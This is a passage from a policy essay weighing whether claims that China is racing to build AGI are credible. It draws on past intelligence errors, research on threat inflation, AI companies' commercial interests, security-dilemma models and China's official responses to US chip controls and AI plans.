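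The nuclear claim depended heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the most nuclear expertise, thought they were for rockets. The tubes were the same size and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The CIA replied that the rockets were probably a cover story. It also relied on army specialists who said the tubes were made too precisely for rockets, but those specialists had not checked how precise such rockets had to be.

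Other mistakes then built on one another. Almost everything the agencies believed about Iraq's supposed mobile germ laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts had satellite pictures that contradicted him, but they attributed the contradiction to Iraqi deception. His story also affected the estimate of chemical weapons, because analysts reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. They also thought activity at Iraqi ammunition depots had increased, without realising that American satellites had started to photograph the depots more often.

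The Commission criticised analysts because their suspicion of Iraq "hardened into a presumption" and they began to require proof that Iraq had no weapons. Some of the nuclear analysts told the Commission that only a reliable and very well-placed source could have persuaded them that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme. The Commission did not blame analysts for their initial suspicion, because Iraq had used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors.

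Official American policy also put the burden of proof on Iraq. This was a reasonable way to decide how to treat Iraq, because the United Nations had ordered it to disarm in 1991 and it had obstructed inspections. Its failure to account for old stocks could justify sanctions or more inspections, whether or not the stocks still existed. The mistake was to use the same rule to decide whether Iraq still had them. A government can behave suspiciously even when it has nothing to hide. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stocks after the Gulf War but continued to sow confusion about them, because he wanted to look strong as well as to escape sanctions.

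Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, and the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. Some American officials had begun to doubt Curveball, but nobody told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, before he presented the case to the Security Council. The WMD Commission found no sign that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements. However, a line quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* shows that the commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. It could therefore explain why the estimate was wrong, but could not determine whether a better one would have prevented the war.

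### Why these cases give no error rate

These cases were included because they are famous mistakes, so they cannot show how often such claims have been true, which an official who knows little about China might want as a starting point. Forecasts that were roughly right, such as one of Soviet tanks, get less attention, and a correct warning may be forgotten if it led to sensible precautions.

Garthoff lists nine less famous errors about Soviet forces in the 1950s, none of which had an important effect on policy. Five were overestimates, including those of submarines and aircraft carriers, and four were underestimates, including those of medium bombers and uranium production. This list is closer to a fair sample than the famous errors are, though it still leaves out everything the analysts got right.

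The cases are not independent either, because the surprise of 1991 helped cause the mistake of 2002. Counting them as one error in each direction would therefore be misleading. The balance of errors also depends on the choice of subject, since adding surprise attacks, such as Pearl Harbor or the Arab attack on Israel in 1973, would make underestimates look far more common and more damaging.

### Comparing the mistakes

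The cases can still help to explain how people go wrong and what puts them right.

| Mistaken belief | What would have changed people's minds | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany may be ahead | Proof that it was not | Captured papers, 1944 |
| No Soviet atomic bomb before 1950 | Proof that the Soviets had the uranium | Dust from the test, 1949 |
| The Soviets are far ahead in bombers and missiles | Proof that they had not built them | Spy planes and satellites, 1956–61 |
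| Iraq is years from a nuclear weapon | Signs of a coordinated programme | Inspectors, 1991 |
| The Soviets have no vast germ weapons programme | Proof that they were cheating | Defectors, 1989 and 1992 |
| Iraq has banned weapons | Proof that it did not | A search of the country, 2003–04 |

People made mistakes whichever side had the burden of proof. The analysts who dismissed the Bitterfeld calcium underestimated a rival and those who dismissed the Iraqi rockets overestimated one, but both groups used a strong belief to explain away the best evidence against it. Someone who is sure that China is racing, or sure that it is not, could do the same with a new Chinese data centre.

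In most of the overestimates, people knew roughly what a rival could do and assumed it would do as much as it could. Before the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, they knew the Soviet Union wanted a bomb but misjudged how quickly it could build one. Both mistakes are possible with China. Altman made the first in his 2017 claim, when he treated a capable rival as one that had already decided to build AGI. Americans who were surprised by DeepSeek's progress had made the second, by misjudging how quickly China could advance.

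These disputes were usually settled by a photograph, an inspection, a captured file or a person who had been inside the programme, and rarely by better reasoning alone. Even then, governments revised their estimates more readily than their plans. The White House did refuse extra bombers after the U-2 flights, but the United States continued the Manhattan Project after finding that it had no German rival, and kept building up its missiles after finding that there was no missile gap.

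The overestimates of Iraq's weapons did the clearest harm. Almost 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed. The claimed bomber and missile gaps mainly cost money, though they also left both sides with more nuclear weapons that could be mishandled. The underestimates did less damage than they might have. The Soviets never used Biopreparat's weapons in a war, and Iraq did not yet have a nuclear bomb when it invaded Kuwait, an invasion that led to weapons inspections.

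Some of that was luck. A defender of the worst-case rule can fairly say that a single underestimate of a rival's AI could be worse than all these overestimates together. The record doesn't disprove this, because none of these rivals gained a decisive strategic advantage. But none of the overestimates led a government to build something that might escape its control, so the record may also understate the harm of overestimating a rival's AI.

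## Who makes claims about China's AI plans, and what they are used to obtain

The US air force, which would operate the new Minuteman missiles, forecast four times as many Soviet missiles for mid-1961 as the army and navy did. Its officers may well have believed their figures, but anyone who knew what the air force stood to gain had good reason to ask for a second opinion.

Claims about China's AI plans call for the same caution, because Americans often hear them from AI companies, their investors, and officials who want to help those companies.

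### Threat inflation

Threat inflation means presenting a foreign threat as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. In *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, Thrall and Cramer (2009) measure the exaggeration against what "a disinterested analysis would justify".

The political scientist Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), asked why great powers so often expanded until they harmed themselves. He found that certain industries and branches of government gained from colonies, weapons or economic self-sufficiency. These groups backed one another's demands and told the public that the nation's survival depended on meeting them all. Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter published by the Cato Institute, argues that such groups tend to win because they gain a lot from the policy and organise to get it, while everyone else loses only a little.

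According to Snyder, people who spread these stories often came to believe them, so threat inflation need not involve lying. In 1898 Britain nearly went to war with France over Fashoda, a remote outpost on the upper Nile. The British feared that a handful of French explorers might dam the river and ruin Egypt, and that a revolt there could then cost Britain the Suez Canal and, after that, India. Snyder thinks none of these steps stands up to scrutiny, but the prime minister, normally a sceptic, accepted them.

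Snyder also noticed that expansionists often describe a rival as implacable but too weak or timid to resist. Similarly, in the debate over AI, Aschenbrenner feared lasting Chinese tyranny yet seemed to assume that China would let America reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

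*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann 2004) examines why open democratic debate failed to expose such exaggerations before the invasion of Iraq. The White House controlled the secret evidence. It released part of the October 2002 intelligence estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents, and it publicised stories from Iraqi exiles who stood to gain from Saddam Hussein's fall. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings that summer and autumn, and none questioned the claims about Saddam's intentions or his nuclear programme.

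Kaufmann blames officials rather than the intelligence agencies. The WMD Commission, which reported a year later, found that analysts had made serious mistakes. Both can be right, since officials can exaggerate an estimate that is already wrong.

Kaufmann gives four signs of threat inflation, any one of which is enough:

- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts find plausible.
- They assume the worst on several unrelated questions.
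- They apply a double standard to evidence.
- They argue in a circle, as when officials cited Saddam's hostility as evidence of his weapons and the weapons as evidence of his hostility.

Outsiders can look for these signs without knowing anyone's motives. But according to Thrall and Cramer, realist scholars reply that much apparent threat inflation is an honest attempt to prepare for the worst and looks unreasonable only in hindsight.

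In the 2002 debate over Iraq, the government had secret information about Iraq, whereas most of AI companies' private information is about AI rather than China. They know what their unreleased models can do and how fast those models are improving, but they may know little more about the plans of China's leaders than a careful newspaper reader does. A chief executive can therefore be an expert on how dangerous a Chinese superintelligence would be without being an expert on whether Beijing is trying to build it.

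### A study of who tells the story

"When the Chips Are Down", a paper completed in April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies have used the idea of an AI race with China. It traces the idea through advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, and compares what companies said about China with the policies they wanted. Transformer, which Hashim edits, published a companion article by one of his co-authors.

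They find that companies have used the story to seek military contracts, lighter regulation and changes to export controls. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Two years earlier, he had been trying to win the Chinese government's favor. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, cited China when they urged the Pentagon to spend more. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million deal, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

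These facts show who gained while the story spread, but not that anyone told it in order to gain, or that the Pentagon would have spent less without it, since armies had plenty of other reasons to want AI. Someone who profits after making a claim may also have sincerely believed it. Aschenbrenner, for example, started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essays, and it now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He has profited from his forecast, but people who believe a forecast tend to invest accordingly.

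The paper accepts that some people who tell the story are sincere. In an earlier paper, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and called the race for global dominance "a fiction" in important respects. He argued that the real race to AGI was mostly between American companies. That description fits less well now that Chinese laboratories are working on self-improving AI.

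### The campaign against SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI".

Like the fears about Fashoda, this warning depends on a chain of steps. The tests would have to delay American companies, the delay would have to be longer than their lead, and Chinese companies would have to use the time to overtake them. The slogan supports none of these steps. Scott Alexander later estimated that a package of safety laws would delay America by a few days, which suggests that a delay longer than the lead is very unlikely.

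Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, has also written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". He may well believe this, but he wrote it in an essay against AI safety regulation, and his firm invests in companies that such regulation would affect.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses, so it is hard to know whether the warning about China made any difference.

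### The call for a new Manhattan Project

Two months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this. It mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that America race to build it. Its discussion of China's aims is mostly about China's wish for an AI industry that can withstand American pressure. The commission had evidence that China wanted to grow an AI industry, but it recommended a response to a much more alarming goal.

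Lovely also found embarrassing mistakes. The report refers to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI a model. In a single sentence, it defines AGI both as AI that is at least as good as people at everything and as AI that surpasses the best of them. These mistakes suggest that no AI specialist checked the text, but they are very weak evidence about Beijing's plans, because someone who gets a chatbot's name wrong can still be right about the Politburo.

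The lack of evidence for the claim matters more. Lovely argues that if a commission devoted to studying China could not find any, that is a reason to doubt the claim. This argument is persuasive about public evidence, because the commission had every reason to publish what it had, but less so about secret evidence, which could not have appeared in a public report.

Helberg also had a possible interest in the matter. Transformer describes him as an adviser to Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and he later joined the Trump administration. But the commission has twelve members, chosen by leaders of both parties in Congress, so one member's connections don't explain its recommendation well. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay in the Cairo Review, Paul Triolo writes that most Washington think tanks had come to see the competition as one that only one side can win. The commissioners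 may simply have shared that view.

### OpenAI's requests in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030". The date matches the one China set in 2017 for leading the world in AI, but that target is weak evidence of a race to AGI.

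Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document, at least one in every proposal. OpenAI wanted data centres built faster, more use of AI in government, and freedom to train its models on copyrighted work. It also wanted relief from state laws, which it said could "undermine" national security, and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead.

OpenAI would have wanted all of this even if China had no AI industry. The proposals may still be good, and building data centres faster might be worthwhile for other reasons. But when a company uses fear of a rival to justify everything it already wants, it probably hasn't used that fear to choose between policies. A disinterested analyst would expect the same fear to justify some expensive duties too, such as strict rules on protecting models from theft.

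The argument for the copyright proposal is that Chinese developers train on whatever they can get, so American companies will lose if they have to ask permission. To judge this, the government would need to know how much permission would cost and how much worse the models would be without the copyrighted work. It would also have to consider alternatives, such as letting companies use the work for a fixed fee paid to authors. If that worked, America could keep its lead and authors would still be paid.

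Other AI companies made requests similar to OpenAI's. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic, which supports more regulation than most of its competitors, asked the government to remove "barriers to rapid AI deployment" and warned that an energy shortage might drive developers abroad. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI after supporters argued that America would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law.

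### Replies to the calls for a slowdown

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. Three senior politicians answered with China.

President Trump said that whoever wins AI wins. He also wrote that America was leading China and would continue to do so. He offered no evidence for either statement in the words Rendall and colleagues quote. The New York Times reported that he thought the country needed only a smart president to control AI. If America is ahead, it has room to slow down a little.

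House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium was impossible without America losing its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. His objection does not address Amodei's plan, which was to slow down only as far as America's lead allowed.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that staying ahead of China was important but that laboratories should be accountable for what they make, which is compatible with quite strict regulation. Earlier in the year he had said that "the real threat to AI safety" would be any other nation setting the global standard. That claim is about who should write the rules and leaves open how strict they should be.

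These quotations come from brief remarks, and officials may have had secret intelligence they could not discuss. Still, the public had no way to check their conclusion about China. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a long tradition in both American parties of persuading people through fear, so it would be wrong to blame this habit on one administration.

### Giving up regulation to win

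Abiri calls the argument behind many of these statements the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, and asks whether giving up the rules would improve it. He thinks it would do so only if a lead gained through speed lasted, regulation slowed companies down a great deal, and the gain in speed made the country safer overall.

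On the first point, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, which suggests that leads are short. But a supporter of racing can use the same figures to argue that America must hurry, and a small gap in test scores can hide a larger one in what the models can do.

On the second point, Abiri argues that clear rules can speed companies up by removing uncertainty. He says that environmental standards created the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, which overstates the role of regulation. His case is stronger on the third point, where he argues that without rules everyone gets easier access to tools for disinformation and biological weapons, including the rivals that deregulation was meant to defeat.

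Some speakers cite China as a rival that will win if America regulates AI, while others cite it as a heavily regulated country that America should not imitate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, finds "AI nationalism" in some of the testimony, meaning the belief that American companies promote the country's values and interests. One executive, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against copying China's regulations, which he said harm the public.

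Both could be true if Chinese rules were harsh on speech but easy on developers. In 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license all generative AI in advance, and Abiri takes this as a sign that fear of losing weakens regulation in China too. But the government kept security assessments and required companies to register their algorithms. So an American safety law would not put a burden on American companies that their Chinese competitors escape entirely.

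### Opposite policies from the same premise

People have used the fear of losing to China to argue for both tighter and looser limits on selling it chips. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that Huawei's low output makes chips China's weak point and that Washington should keep the limits tight. Amodei agrees.

Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the limits "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. The administration has since let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government does not consistently act as if it were in a race.

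The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by winning. People who want tight limits mostly fear that China will get AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction", and David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* similarly urges the government to promote and spread American AI so that other countries do not build on Chinese systems.

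If the race is for customers, America would lose money and influence by losing it. That would be serious, but far less so than domination by a Chinese superintelligence, so it could justify only a much smaller risk of catastrophe. A politician who calls both contests "the AI race" can use the fear of Chinese domination to defend a policy meant to win customers.

Looser and tighter export limits each serve some companies' commercial interests. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology companies began to look abroad once export limits had stopped being profitable for them. Nvidia gains from looser limits because it sells chips, while Anthropic gains from tighter ones because it competes with Chinese developers. Officials cannot choose between the two policies based on the claim that China must not win. They need to know how fast Huawei would improve under each.

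### What a motive proves

Someone who gains from a claim will often make it whether or not it is true, so hearing it from them should change our minds only a little. In the table, a listener starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that China is racing. The other figures are invented.

| Who says that China is racing | Chance they would say so if it is | Chance they would say so if it is not | New estimate |
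|---|---|---|---|
| A company that gains from the claim | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| An independent specialist | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| A campaigner for a pause | 60% | 5% | 92% |

When a company profits from a claim about China's AI plans, its word is weak evidence, but it still makes the claim slightly more likely to be true. Critics who conclude that the claim must be false because the company profits from it are therefore mistaken. The most persuasive source is a campaigner who would prefer the claim to be false.

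A company that benefits from exaggerating China's AI plans also has a reason to look for evidence of them. Suppose a company that stood to gain billions would have a 50 per cent chance of finding and publishing good evidence if China were racing, and no chance if it were not. If it publishes nothing, a reader who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that China was racing should lower that to 33 per cent. The drop would be much smaller for a company with no sources in China, but such a company should not sound as certain about China as Altman did with intelligence officials in 2017.

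### The critics' interests

People who dismiss the race have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks and might be expected to like articles that weaken the case for racing. But a funder's identity is a poor guide to what its recipients will say. The same foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two research groups that the article says helped shape the Biden administration's limits on chip sales, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million.

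China's government has a much plainer interest, which is to get the chip limits lifted. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say that Amodei and his opponents in Washington both want to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, says that no company will really slow down and that each only wants the others to. He gives no evidence about any company's plans, and he assumes the worst about American companies in the same way that people who apply the worst-case rule assume the worst about China.

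Some of the article's claims are still worth taking seriously. Amodei did ask for tighter chip controls, as anyone can check by reading his essay. Abiri's argument can also be checked, because it uses published documents. He teaches law at Peking University, which might make a suspicious reader wonder about his motives, but the reader can test his argument without trusting him. A speaker's motives matter most when the only evidence offered is "I've heard things."

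### The companies' defence

AI companies can answer that they talk about China because the danger is real, and point to what the Chinese government and army already do with AI. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that if America paused, it would "hand over its power" to adversaries who do not share its values. The companies would add that they understand AI better than most of their critics, and that every industry asks the government for policies that help it.

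They can also say that the critics have cause and effect backwards. Someone who already thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be a disaster has a good reason to start or join an American AI company, and will then own shares in it.

This answers the charge of dishonesty well, and Amodei's call for a slowdown supports this answer, since his own company would have to slow down too. But it does less to show that the belief is correct. As Thrall and Cramer explain, psychologists have found that people can sincerely think they are serving their country while their judgement is biased towards what benefits them. An honest executive may therefore be as unreliable about China as a cynical one, and has the same need for evidence that others can check.

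## Whether acting on the claim makes it come true

Chinese officials can read what American executives and politicians say about a race and see the data centres and chip limits that follow. If they conclude that America is racing to AGI, they may decide to race too. An American's claim that China is racing could be false when it is made and become true because other Americans acted on it.

### The security dilemma

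John Herz named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each fears attack, so it gathers power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and no group ever has enough power to stop worrying. This can happen even if every group wants only safety.

In a 1978 article, Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. AI meets the second condition. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often the same thing. A Chinese official who looks at an American data centre can't tell whether it will be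 used to design medicines or plan attacks.

### Two ways to misjudge a rival

In a 1976 book, Jervis compared two accounts of how states blunder into war, which MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarise. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes another, expecting it to behave better. The other state becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state decides that it was too mild and threatens more. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions, also expecting better behaviour, but the other state takes them as weakness and demands more. When the first state finally refuses, the other doesn't believe the refusal. People usually cite the First World War as an example of the spiral model and the Second as an example of the deterrence model.

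American racing makes a Chinese race more likely if the spiral model fits China, but American restraint makes it more likely if the deterrence model fits. According to the teaching notes, threats and concessions sometimes both work and sometimes both fail.

Facts alone often don't settle which model is right. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) wrote that the two camps in the Cold War debate shared much the same values and methods but disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted. He compared their problem to looking at a ball with one eye. A nearby golf ball and a distant basketball can make the same image on the retina, and without other clues the viewer can't tell which it is. Similarly, a Chinese drive to make advanced chips looks the same whether Beijing fears being cut off or hopes to dominate others.

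Jervis did not think it irrational to interpret new facts in light of existing beliefs, since nobody can interpret facts without prior beliefs. But someone who already believes that China is aggressive will see its offer of talks as a trick, while someone who believes that China is frightened will see its military programme as a sign that it needs reassurance.

### The threshold when the rival responds

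The basic threshold formula assumed that the chance of the rival racing is the same whatever we do. To drop that assumption, let *q*<sub>H</sub> be the chance that it races if we hold back and *q*<sub>R</sub> the chance that it races if we race. As before, *D* is how bad the rival's victory would be compared with an AI catastrophe, *w* is a racing rival's chance of winning, and *c* is the chance of a catastrophe. The expected harm is

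holding back: *c*<sub>H</sub> + *q*<sub>H</sub> × *D* × *w*<sub>H</sub>

racing: *c*<sub>R</sub> + *q*<sub>R</sub> × *D* × *w*<sub>R</sub>

Racing is therefore better when

*D* × (*q*<sub>H</sub> × *w*<sub>H</sub> − *q*<sub>R</sub> × *w*<sub>R</sub>) > *c*<sub>R</sub> − *c*<sub>H</sub>

Suppose that *D* is 0.5, that a racing rival has a 50 per cent chance of winning if we hold back and 20 per cent if we race, and that racing adds 5 points of catastrophe risk.

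| How the rival responds | *q*<sub>H</sub> | *q*<sub>R</sub> | Harm that racing prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It takes no notice of us | 40% | 40% | 6 points | Racing |
| Our racing provokes it | 40% | 80% | 2 points | Holding back |
| Our restraint tempts it | 60% | 40% | 11 points | Racing |

In the second row, racing is the wrong choice even though the rival had a 40 per cent chance of racing anyway. A much smaller response from the rival would also make it the wrong choice. With these figures, racing stops being worthwhile once it raises the rival's chance of racing from 40 to 50 per cent.

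The less likely a rival is to race, the more we can lose by provoking it. If the chance that it would race was only 20 per cent and our racing raised that above 50 per cent, the rival would be more likely to win than if we had done nothing.

As in the basic formula, a fixed 5 points is a simplification. Our racing would probably raise the total risk of catastrophe by more than 5 points in the second row, where it provokes the rival into taking risks too, and by less in the third, where our restraint would have led the rival to take them.

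Once America is racing, nobody can observe what China would have done otherwise. Supporters of racing will say that a later Chinese crash programme proves them right, even though, with the table's figures, such a programme is 80 per cent likely if America's race provokes China and only 40 per cent likely if China takes no notice. Evidence from before the American race began is therefore much more informative.

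### The "triple risk"

Rendall and colleagues fear that America will provoke China in this way. They think America could lose an AI race, and that the race could lead to war or to people losing control of AI altogether.

If China is not trying to build superintelligence, America can't lose a race to build it. In that case, an American policy that draws China into a race creates the risk of losing that the policy is supposed to prevent.

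War becomes more likely partly because AI is hard to measure. Governments can count planes and missiles, but two governments may honestly disagree about whose AI is stronger, and each may expect to win a fight. One may also be wrong about its own strength because the other has secretly hacked its systems. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack early on, because attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous and officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The second reason is already out of date. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, and the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

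The weakest part of the paper is the link between American talk and Chinese action. Rendall and colleagues say that China "may feel compelled" to race if the story of a race takes hold, but they cite only a magazine essay for this and offer no evidence from China. For their argument to work, the response must be real but need not be certain, since a fairly small one can make racing the worse choice.

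### How hostility and information affect a race

The model by Armstrong and colleagues helps explain why a race can get more dangerous even if no new team joins. The model draws each team's skill at random between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and each team chooses how much safety to give up. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the less safe the winner is, the more likely a disaster is. If one team cuts its precautions a little, the others have a reason to cut theirs, until no team gains by cutting further.

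How far they go depends on what the model calls enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks that another team's success would be as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| *μ* | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
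| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own. A team that knows a competitor is close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety, while a team that knows nothing has to choose one level of caution for every situation. But if teams already know their own skill, learning each other's can reduce the risk, as in the second row, where skill matters little and the teams are not very hostile.

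Enmity matters more for claims about China. Persuading American leaders that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe raises their enmity to 1, and Chinese leaders who hear this may come to feel the same about an American victory. Both would then accept more danger, even though neither had built anything new. But the model can't show that such talk starts a race, because it assumes every team is already racing.

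Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the volume on the AGI race, worries less about rivals knowing how strong each other's AI is. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows who is ahead, because governments may then miscalculate and fight, so a faster and more open race might be safer. In the same volume, Miles Brundage replies that the problem is speed, because it makes companies cut corners. Armstrong's team and Kreps could both be right, because the team is concerned with accidents and she is mainly concerned with war. If each side knows how strong the other's AI is, war might be less likely and accidents more likely.

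Some experimental evidence also suggests that people copy a competitor's risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and the odds were nearly twice as high in the fullest versions of the analysis. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, and those ahead took fewer.

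These results fit the spiral model, but they come from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their original hypotheses failed. They had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent instead of 60, but found no difference. Players in the game also endangered only themselves by taking risks. Governments might be more cautious about a shared catastrophe, or less cautious if other people would suffer most of the harm.

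### How China has reacted

The clearest sign of feedback is in chips. In October 2022 the United States sharply limited sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Paul Triolo, writing in The Cairo Review, calls the idea of an arms race to AGI a "self-fulfilling prophecy" and points to Huawei's part in China's drive to make its own chips. Beijing also retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals. China had already set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, but the US limits made the programme more urgent and gave Chinese chip makers customers who could no longer buy the best foreign products.

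*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes how each side uses the results of US limits on chip sales to China to justify its next step. Nvidia made a weaker chip, the H800, that it could legally sell there. DeepSeek trained its model on H800s and did well. A committee of the US House of Representatives took this as a sign that the limits had gaps, which suggested tightening them. Xinhua, China's state news agency, said that America was trying to "strangle" Chinese industry and that sanctions only forced Chinese companies to innovate. In Liu and Widder's account, people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, and then cite the spending and restrictions as proof of the race. Chip limits and the Chinese response to them are therefore poor evidence for the original claim, although this circularity doesn't make the claim false.

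Making chips at home could leave China better able to win a race to AGI later, even though it is not the same as racing. Chip limits might therefore reduce China's chance of winning now but raise it in ten years.

China's reaction to the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 was much milder, although the plan was titled "Winning the Race". The next day's transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025*, records Guo saying that the emphasis should be on sharing AI's benefits, not on "confrontation and competition". Two days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China released its own *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which calls AI an "international public good". Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new international organisation for AI, according to Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan*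 (2025). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*.

China had invited representatives of more than 40 countries and international organisations to the 2025 conference, so it must have planned the event long before the American plan came out. The conference was a bid to lead on global rules, and the American plan mostly made it look better timed. In the commentary *Behind America's New AI Policy*, Xiao (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, treats the American plan mainly as deregulation influenced by Silicon Valley conservatives and does not suggest that China should speed up in response.

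Official language has since become harsher, but the official position has stayed the same. In April 2026 the foreign ministry accused Washington of "technological coercion" (Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion*). In July the commerce ministry called threats of sanctions against Chinese AI companies "AI hegemony" (Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms*). After Amodei's essay in September, Guo complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Chen (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. But he also repeated, word for word, a sentence from July 2025 about the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".

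Chinese policy has changed too, most notably when AGI entered the Five-Year Plan in March 2026. That followed years of American talk about a race and years of rapid progress in AI, and either could explain it. An achievement can provoke a rival without any talk of a race. Google's DeepMind built its AlphaGo program to win at the board game Go, but its victory over a human champion alarmed Beijing. In 2017 The New York Times reported that two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI compared the victory to a Sputnik moment.

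Race talk has not prevented cooperation so far, either. Less than two weeks after Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, he and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Bessent said that in November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The United States also set new limits on AI chips that month, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists them among the strains on the relationship.

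The talks are equally good evidence for the deterrence model and the spiral model. Someone who believes in deterrence can say that American strength persuaded Xi to talk, while someone who believes in the spiral can say that the two leaders were frightened by where the race was heading.

### Rivals with reasons of their own

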